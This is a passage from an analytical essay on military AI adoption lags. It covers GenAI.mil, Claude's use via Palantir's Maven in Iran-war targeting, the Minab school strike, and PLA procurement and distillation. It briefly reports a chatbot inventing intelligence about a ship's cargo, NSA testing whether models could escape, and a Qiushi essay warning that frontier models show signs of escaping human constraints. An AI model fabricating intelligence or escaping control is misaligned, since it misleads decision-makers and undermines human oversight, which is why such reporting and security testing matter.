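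The exact model versions are harder to trace. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced "Gemini for Government" without naming the version, so outsiders can't work out how old the model was when staff received it.

Claude was deployed differently from the others. Anthropic said in June 2025 that national security agencies were already using a version of it on classified networks, and the military reportedly used it for targeting in the war with Iran, but most Pentagon staff never got access. According to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), officials had planned to add Claude to GenAI.mil, but Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful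 purpose. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled in late August that these actions were illegal.

A military can therefore use a model in war without giving it to most of its staff. It can also lose a model it has already adopted, for reasons unrelated to how well the model works.

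### ChatGPT's delayed arrival

Pentagon staff waited 203 days for ChatGPT after it was announced, although it needed no new equipment on their desks. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised a custom version for unclassified work such as summarising policy documents and drafting contracts. In mid-June, OpenAI expected it to arrive in "early July", according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). Staff got it on 31 August, about eight weeks later than that estimate.

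Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon needed a separate version of ChatGPT because it can't put sensitive information into the commercial one. Engineers preparing a model for the portal have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on and anticipate what people will ask. While DISA builds this environment, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". Nextgov attributes the overall wait to months of security testing, though it doesn't explain why the July date slipped.

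None of this work involved retraining units or rewriting doctrine. Of the eight barriers Steckler lists, ChatGPT mainly faced testing, bureaucracy and some technical integration. Officials told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat, and OpenAI considered ChatGPT a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. A model for a submarine or a front-line unit would have to run with less connectivity and computing power, which would probably require more engineering and testing.

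An AGI might take even longer to approve, since security agencies would have more reason to worry about it getting out, but a government that thought a rival was close behind might cut the tests short. The ChatGPT case suggests that security approval alone can take months even when leaders are demanding speed, but it doesn't show which of these outcomes is more likely.

### What the user counts leave out

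Before GenAI.mil opened, officials counted about 80,000 users of generative AI in the department. The portal had more than a million users within two months, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports almost 1.7 million by the start of July, which was more than half the workforce after seven months.

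But these totals include anyone who has ever used the portal, so they can rise even if most people try it once and stop. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May, or about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months, roughly two a week. Use varied widely around this average, and many users had joined only recently. The portal's AI agents, which staff customise for particular tasks, may have had even lighter use. The department had more than 100,000 agents by April and had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions by late May, or about nine per agent.

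Officials have also given figures that are hard to reconcile. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, another senior official, James Mazol, put the number of almost daily users at about 500,000 (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). Mazol's figure, about one in six staff, is probably closer to the truth, because Michael seems to have counted everyone who had used the portal as a daily user.

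Mazol also said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil in total. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure for a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's number may have been out of date, since officials had given the same one in July, or the two officials may have counted users differently.

The bigger problem is that none of these numbers separates use by a soldier planning an attack from use by a clerk filling in a travel form. Most known uses are closer to the clerk's. Michael's examples were writing a job description and drafting a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, and he said he was talking about "the average employee", not warfighters in Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also describes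 routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting.

Faster contracts and better maintenance records could eventually matter in a war by putting more aircraft in the air. But evidence against the adoption-lag argument would have to show new models being used, within months of release, for tasks that change military outcomes, and GenAI.mil provides no such public evidence. It does show that millions of people can get access to a model long before their organisation works differently, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

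### The 30-day deadline

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has set itself a much shorter deadline than any of the waits above. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, it ordered its chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that the military could deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026). It also made this a primary criterion for buying models in future.

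ChatGPT took 203 days, nearly seven times the strategy's deadline. That alone doesn't show that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the strategy counts from a model's public release and the 203 days run from OpenAI's announcement of a custom product. OpenAI could have released the version that staff eventually received at any point in between. On launch day, staff got GPT-5.4 Terra, and a person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, would follow "soon". Whether the Pentagon had already missed its deadline for the newer model depends on how long that model had been public. Staff also waited more than eight months for Grok after the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* said it was coming soon.

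Later versions could arrive much faster. DISA now has a working environment for ChatGPT, so an update might need only new security tests. If so, most of the long wait went to one-time setup work, the kind that advocates of an adoption race want done before AGI arrives.

The strategy aims to bring wartime speed to a peacetime military. It tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Its most striking claim for the racing debate is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It predicts that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade, so it evidently doesn't treat a long transformation as a reason to slow down. However, it describes a race to integrate AI and doesn't mention AGI.

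Access to a chatbot is only a beginning by the strategy's own standard, under which an "AI-first" force would have to redesign its procedures and ways of fighting as if current AI had existed when it created them. GenAI.mil is one of seven priority projects. Others are closer to combat, including one to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Each project had six months to give its users a first demonstration. Even a successful demonstration would be a long way from changing how units fight.

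The government announced military access to advanced AI before it had finished extending that access across classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June directive about AI in national security says that agreements with eight companies in May placed advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters". In late September, according to Harper, Mazol still described the spread of frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as something the department was going to do. Some units may already have had such models, as Claude's history suggests.

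Part of the difficulty is physical, because even software can require new buildings before a whole military can use it. Michael said in June that secret work needs its own clouds, cut off from other systems, so the Pentagon can't simply rent more commercial capacity. It has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers and other computing infrastructure. Cameron Stanley, who runs the chief digital and AI office, said in September that a shortage of computing power would be hard to overcome.

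### The dispute over the Pentagon's AI office

Whether leaders can shorten the lag may also depend on who is in charge of adoption. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief digital and AI office into its research office, which had previously been its equal in rank. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) called this a demotion. They argued that it would tell the armed forces that AI was still a research project and would push useful tools back into the normal, slow budget process. Plumb had run the AI office, so she knew its work well but was also defending her own record.

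GenAI.mil, built by a team inside the research office, opened less than four months later. This is evidence against the simplest version of their warning, because the move didn't prevent a fast launch, at least for general office software.

Plumb and Horowitz were concerned about more than office software. Their best example of successful adoption was a programme that helps American headquarters around the world combine information and act on it. The AI office had operators work directly with engineers and senior leaders, and the programme took 18 months to reach a minimum usable version and another six to spread globally. In those two years the headquarters changed how they worked as well as adopting new software, so the programme came closer to changing how units fight than GenAI.mil has. No public record shows how long a comparable programme has taken since the reorganisation, so it is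 too early to say that Plumb and Horowitz were wrong.

Two years is still short compared with the decades that many historical cases took, and the programme used AI much weaker than today's. But it improved how existing headquarters handled information and didn't replace their commanders or weapons, so it is better evidence about AGI as a planning assistant than about AGI running a war.

### What an adequate measure would need

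The US military had adopted Claude even though GenAI.mil didn't offer it. Armed forces may well use AI most seriously in classified work, which outsiders usually learn about from leaks, lawsuits or wars, so public launch dates could make the lag between a model's release and its military use look too long. They could also make it look too short, because a launch doesn't prove that anyone is using the model, and the customised model that soldiers receive may be older than the one the public already has.

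A useful public measure would track each version of a model, rather than each brand, and record when the company released it, when officials approved it for each classification level, and how many people in each kind of job used it each week. Governments won't publish details of current operations, but they could report a year later that a model had contributed to one. To detect a change in how units fight, the military could run exercises with similar units, some with the model and some without, and compare how long they took to plan a mission and how often they made serious mistakes.

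The measure would also have to include models that the military never fielded. If companies released ten models in a year and the Pentagon fielded four of them after an average of five months, reporting a five-month lag would be misleading because it would leave out the other six, which might be fielded later or never. Withdrawals such as Claude's should count too.

Much of this information may already exist. The January strategy requires the AI office to measure how fast its priority projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. It also requires monthly reports on speed to senior officials. Congress could ask for an unclassified summary. The racing argument also depends on China's lag, which even a perfect American record would not cover.

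## AI-assisted targeting in the Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran is the strongest recent evidence that armed forces can adopt new AI quickly. The war began on 28 February 2026, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that this was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also report that commanders used Claude to help generate and rank the targets, less than three years after Anthropic first released it. Choosing targets directly affects the fighting, unlike most known uses of GenAI.mil.

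Commanders reached Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the data company Palantir makes for the military.

### What Maven does

Maven began in 2017 as what *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) calls a narrow experiment to help analysts get through drone footage. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor.

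The software now combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision puts yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone images. A user can select a target, compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

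In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would matter.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Large language models let analysts question the system in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. Commanders can also ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

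### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

According to the most widely repeated figures, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision and 5,000 with Claude. Steckler attributes these figures to an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government. The official spoke anonymously to the journalist Katrina Manson for the book *Project Maven*. The figures are one person's estimates and don't show how many of the extra targets were worth attacking.

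According to the White House, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, far below Maven's claimed capacity of 5,000 a day. Even the first day's total was close to the 1,000 that computer vision alone supposedly allowed. The strike figures therefore don't show that Claude increased the number of attacks, although it may have improved the choice of targets or saved staff time.

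The supply of weapons may have limited strikes more than the supply of targets did. The war revealed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around its stocks of munitions over 90 days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). A force that can fire 300 missiles a day gains little from raising its daily list of targets from 1,000 to 5,000.

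The military used the software heavily. Classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). At one point its users went through about 20 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) a day. But the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use had produced in Iran.

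The latest public figures on Maven's accuracy are Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has changed too much since then for these figures to describe its performance in Iran.

### Why military AI might spread unusually fast

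Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through civilian life, but they treat military AI as an exception that needs separate analysis. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at the US Military Academy, tries to provide that analysis in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, published in Lawfare less than two weeks into the war. Sullivan argues that the pressures that make hospitals and companies cautious are weak in armed forces and sometimes have the opposite effect.

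Commanders face pressure to use unfamiliar AI tools because they risk losing to an enemy who uses them, whereas doctors who rely on such a tool risk a lawsuit if it harms a patient. The Pentagon's January strategy adds to the pressure on commanders because it allows a review of resources for units whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI.

Armed forces also don't suffer most of the consequences of their mistakes. Taxpayers pay for failed projects, and civilians can die whether a targeting system works badly or well. Sullivan reports that AI tools raised the number of targets Israel's military identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Under the law of war, militaries weigh expected civilian harm separately for each strike, so total deaths can rise sharply even if every strike is lawful. In Ukraine, a government-backed programme lets foreign companies test weapons at the front without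 waiting months for permits, while Ukrainians bear the risk of failure.

Secrecy makes failures hard to detect. A judge may notice when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but outsiders can seldom check whether a classified targeting system picked the right building.

Sullivan explains why an army might field AI before knowing how well it works, which is a good reason not to estimate military adoption from adoption in hospitals and offices. The argument is less convincing for armed forces in general, because the Pentagon had most of the same incentives and still took seven years to get the Fire Scout helicopter from contract to clearance. As Sullivan acknowledges, a military shielded from the consequences of failure can also end up paying for weapons that never reach a battlefield. The Gaza figures, like Maven's, are counts of targets and don't measure military results.

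### What the faster strikes achieved

Steckler accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran, but argues that this brought neither strategic success nor a change in how the United States fights. He compares the campaign with Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that American commanders were still launching strikes on Iran in July.

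The lack of strategic success doesn't prove that Maven added little military power, because a war with unrealistic aims can go badly however good the targeting software is. But it does count against treating fast targeting as a sign of decisive advantage. The United States was using some of the world's best AI against a much weaker country without nuclear weapons, and still struggled to get the outcome it wanted. AGI might do better, but the Iran war can't confirm that.

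Steckler's claim about how the United States fights is harder to accept in full. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at a conference in September, in remarks reported by Defense One, that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. He said the most successful organisations had changed how they operated instead of just automating old procedures. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, a headquarters has changed a great deal, but that is still far short of the "AI-first" force in the January strategy.

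Kane and Chaudhry are more concerned with how few people have made such changes. They argue that military competition depends more on how broadly a force integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced version first. CSIS's figures imply that Maven had roughly 80,000 users in 2026, including some in allied forces. That is equivalent to less than 3% of the Pentagon's three million staff. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of Pentagon employees were using AI in June, even with chatbots included.

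The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August it had not commented on their status. Stanley said in September that getting from a public call for proposals to permission to run a system on military networks could still take 18 months.

Kane and Chaudhry think evaluation is falling even further behind. The military could test an older AI system once because it did one job and stayed the same, but generative models do many jobs and keep changing. In May the Pentagon went from one to eight AI suppliers on its most secret networks without a matching increase in testers, lawyers or testing facilities. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but didn't assign the work to an office or fund it. Like Steckler, Kane and Chaudhry warn that hurried testing could discourage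 soldiers from using a system.

Soldiers may also trust a model too much. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, though the article is mainly about a much deadlier error.

### The strike on the school in Minab

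On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, lists at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Torpey puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 182 people killed, 168 of them children.

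The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces, and US databases still listed the whole compound as military. Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, writes that walls and separate entrances had apparently cut the school off from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven processed the outdated entry along with other possible targets and recommended it as a target for the first day.

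Officials disagree about how much AI contributed. Those who spoke to Bloomberg said some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory intelligence, though it is unclear why they thought it would. According to Klare, officials had told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and had blamed human error. GZERO Media argued that people were blaming AI without evidence that the military had used it. Bloomberg later reported that the site was in Maven, but a wrong database entry could have led to the same strike without any AI.

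CNN's sources gave another explanation, saying that senior commanders rushing to provide targets bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If so, the problem was more that people overrode the software's warnings than that the software failed to give them. Central Command's staff working to prevent civilian harm had also fallen from ten to one, and nobody in the Pentagon's remaining teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

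Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported, citing an unnamed official, that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Investigators gave Central Command a report in April. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been all but complete for months, according to Torpey. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg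 report that it would not be released until after the November elections. A United Nations mission, which has published its own findings, found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was indiscriminate and that the United States had therefore committed a war crime.

Whatever Maven's share of the blame, it had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes, but checking whether a building was still a military base had not sped up to match. Software can do some of that checking, as Palantir's new features suggest, but the military also has to connect its databases and employ people to investigate doubtful sites. Secrecy makes these improvements harder. CNN's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid mistakes.

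### A fast addition to a slow platform

Adding a language model to Maven took much less time than building the system around it. American forces reportedly used Claude in a major war about 15 months after Palantir announced it would be available on classified networks. By then, the military had spent nearly nine years connecting data, improving computer vision and teaching staff to use Maven. The Pentagon ordered that Maven be made a formal, long-term programme in its budget only in March 2026.

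Switching models can also take time. After the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he couldn't easily start using other companies' models because connecting them to classified systems took a lot of work. This should get easier as more suppliers join those networks.

A state that already had a platform like Maven might therefore use AGI to help choose targets within a year or so, and sooner in an emergency. A rival without one could take much longer. It wouldn't necessarily need nine years, though, since it could copy what worked and start with better AI than existed in 2017. In targeting, the leader could have longer to use its advantage, and both sides could have less time to negotiate.

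But finding targets faster would add to a state's power only if the state had enough weapons to hit them and hitting them served its aims. An AGI connected to Maven might choose better targets than Claude, but it would start with the same missile stocks and the same databases, including any that still listed a school as a military base.

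## Evidence on how fast China's military adopts AI

The usable lead depends on how long both the American military and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) take to adopt AI, and American adoption records cover only the first. Outsiders have no Chinese equivalent of GenAI.mil's user counts, so most research relies on the procurement notices the PLA posts.

### What the PLA buys and from whom

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published two large studies of these notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They counted 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts.

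Nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. Together, these private companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. One of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system and another for decision-support software. But state-owned firms won larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average, compared with $170,000 for the private companies. McFaul and colleagues think China may have had some success in bringing competition to a historically inefficient defence industry.

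The PLA published 1,249 awards between May and December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023. But the 2,090 awards that included a price totaled only $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The Pentagon's four contracts with AI companies in July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million. The Chinese figure leaves out classified purchases, so this comparison is weak evidence of which country spends more on military AI.

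The second study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 requests the PLA made to suppliers in the same two years, none of them for a major weapon. The PLA wanted software to track ships by combining data from many sensors, to recognise submarines from sonar recordings and to produce deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

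Many of the PLA's requests gave suppliers only three to six months to finish the work, though most of the projects had small budgets and were probably experiments or prototypes. The Pentagon's priority AI projects, the closest American comparison, missed their six-month deadline for a first demonstration. The PLA's notices give only due dates, so its suppliers may have missed their deadlines too.

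Probasco and colleagues say that the requests can't show whether the PLA adopted anything or how well it worked. The same kind of notice could have led to a failed prototype or to a system that every brigade now uses. Even the number of requests depends on how researchers search for them. The data company Datenna searched records going back to 2020 for two Chinese keywords and found 1,617 AI tenders (*Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army*, 2025). CSET's broader search found more than five times as many in two years of records. Repeat orders from many units, or reports of a system's use in exercises, would be better evidence of adoption.

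### DeepSeek's route into the armed forces

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. In March, a military unit in Anhui province asked suppliers for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. By the end of that month, the PLA was openly using DeepSeek in non-combat roles, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2025).

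The PLA therefore seems to have started using the model within about two months of its release. Most Pentagon staff waited two years for Gemini. Open weights probably explain part of the difference, because a unit can install a downloaded model on its own network without negotiating with the developer or waiting for a custom version. This is an uneven comparison, however, between the first known Chinese users and general access for three million Americans. It is also unclear what security checks the PLA carried out.

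Later evidence concerns uses closer to combat but is harder to confirm. Reuters found about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News. The projects Reuters described included robot dogs that operate in packs and drone swarms that track targets by themselves. However, Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders that researchers had shown it, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. The state-owned arms maker Norinco also has a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek, the P60. None of these reports describes the PLA relying on DeepSeek in a real operation.

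### Reasons to expect a shorter or longer lag

China's factories are the best reason to expect it to adopt some kinds of military AI faster than the United States. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, components from China's commercial robotics industry go directly into military supply chains. China also makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors. If AGI designed a better drone, China could probably build it in large numbers sooner than the United States could. This advantage would matter much less for planning or hacking, where the main product is software.

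Chinese policy also favours putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued an "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy, and in December eight ministries set detailed targets for manufacturers, from shipbuilders to textile makers. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a Harvard researcher, describes local governments, state investors and large manufacturers working to spread the technology. The PLA could hire engineers trained in these factories. But civilian targets don't change military doctrine, and even in industry, Chen thinks it could take five to ten years to solve the technical problems holding back humanoid robots.

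China, however, has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The US military has used Maven in a large air campaign and has found serious faults in how its staff check targets. The PLA can run exercises, but these may miss such faults, since a designer may not think to include, for example, a school that old records list as a military base. According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers also count combat experience and computing power among America's advantages, but think slow procurement and disputes with AI companies are weakening its position.

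The effect of China's centralised command is harder to predict. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants AI to support decisions partly because it doubts its officers' judgement. Horowitz's theory suggests that senior commanders would welcome such software, since it would strengthen their control instead of threatening their status. But the PLA could then adopt AI quickly and use it badly, because officers whose superiors don't trust them might be reluctant to overrule the software when it was wrong.

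Limits on chips are likely to slow China's development of AGI more than its military's use of smaller models, which need far less computing power. The PLA has asked suppliers for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so it apparently hasn't found Chinese chips good enough for everything. Chen says Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic AI chip market rose from less than 10% before the American export controls of 2022 to nearly 50% three years later. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found more PLA contractors claiming to use only Chinese hardware in 2025, though Reuters could not confirm this, according to The Jerusalem Post. A shortage of chips could still limit how many copies of an AGI the PLA could run at once.

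CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles that Chinese defence experts, including officers, engineers and academics, published between 2020 and 2022. Many of these experts feared that the PLA was behind the US military in both developing and fielding AI. The articles predate DeepSeek's models, and any writers who wanted larger budgets had a reason to emphasise weaknesses.

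It is therefore unclear which military would take longer to adopt AGI. China may well be faster with cheap drones and slower with complex operations that combine several services, in which case the usable lead would differ from one use to another. An American government would take a large risk by assuming that the PLA would be slow at everything.

### Catching up by copying

China can also reduce an American lead by building on American models. Many Chinese laboratories started with Llama, Meta's open-weight model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Another method is distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers.

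AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to improve an Alibaba model. Once they had obtained an answer, they could reuse it without going back to OpenAI.

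Copying especially helps the trailing state while both militaries are still integrating AI. If each military needs three years to adopt a capability, and copying lets China develop it four months after the United States instead of 12, the period when only the United States can use it also shrinks from 12 months to four. The United States can't use its head start to stop China during those three years, because its own forces aren't ready.

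American and Chinese officials disagree about how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. That month, China's commerce ministry rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*).

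Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Cheung (2026) sharply criticizes distillation in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* but calls its role "not decisive". Cheung cites Chinese researchers who got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and a DeepSeek model to say that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest copying, though a model could also pick up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted online.

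Distillation can shorten both America's capability lead and the PLA's adoption lag. One PLA unit wanted AI to summarise sensitive software code but couldn't trust an outside model with classified information. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks, according to a Reuters report published by MyJoyOnline. They found no significant differences between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

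Distillation also produces models small enough for weapons. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used it to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video after losing contact with its operators. The Academy of Military Sciences tried a distilled target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Both were research projects rather than deployments, but Cheung points out that Chinese papers typically appear one to two years after the work, so the PLA may now be further along than they suggest.

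A student model usually learns only some of its teacher's skills. That may be enough for a drone that has to recognise ships, but it would not give China an AGI. The Shanghai researchers also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation also requires access to the teacher model's outputs. If an American company or government agency kept its AGI secret, Chinese developers would have no outputs to train on and no weights to download, so they would have to steal the model or develop their own. Past leads that shrank through copying are therefore a poor guide to how long a secret lead would last.

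American companies can also benefit from copying. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. If China took the lead, American companies could use open weights to catch up, as long as Chinese companies kept releasing their best models.

### AGI or applications

Most of the public evidence suggests that Beijing is putting more effort into applying AI than into reaching AGI first. Chan likewise testified to Congress that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. The "AI+" targets are for factories and services, and the government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The PLA mostly requests tools for specific jobs.

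Chinese companies are nevertheless close to the frontier. When Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it claimed to have matched leading Western models. Chen doesn't see AGI and widespread use of AI as alternatives, and expects better models to help robots spread. China could therefore get close to AGI without a national programme to build it, and public documents can't rule out a secret one.

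Chinese official writing has also begun to treat very advanced AI as a danger. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Qiushi repeated the warning 11 days later in a shorter web article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

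The essay calls for keeping AI under human control at all times while leaving industry room to experiment and getting the full economic benefit of AI. It says unnamed countries have made cooperation on military AI difficult by imposing export controls and damaging trust. It doesn't mention AGI or describe any Chinese military programme.

An essay in a party journal is better evidence of what officials are now allowed to discuss openly than of what the state is building. Fear of losing control could make Chinese leaders more cautious. But leaders who believed an intelligence explosion was possible might also decide that they couldn't let the United States reach one first. Amodei has likewise long warned about AI's dangers while arguing that democracies must stay ahead.

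If Beijing is concentrating on applications, there is less support for the racing argument's premise that a rival is already racing to AGI. China's military AI could still be dangerous without AGI. Many of the PLA's requests were for ways to find ships and submarines, and better detection could put American forces at risk in a war over Taiwan.

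## Tests of uses that need little integration

Hacking is the usual example of a use that needs little integration, and codebreaking, persuasion and some intelligence analysis may also qualify. If one of these could shift the balance between great powers by itself, a state might gain a great deal from reaching AGI first, even if the rest of its armed forces adopted it slowly.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, expects AI adoption to be fastest, and most dangerous, in cyberwarfare. According to the summary of his 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare happens on computers and already moves at machine speed. Scharre otherwise accepts much of the adoption-lag argument. He thinks it will take decades before combat in general moves faster than humans can make decisions,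 and that working out how to use a technology matters more than getting it first.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

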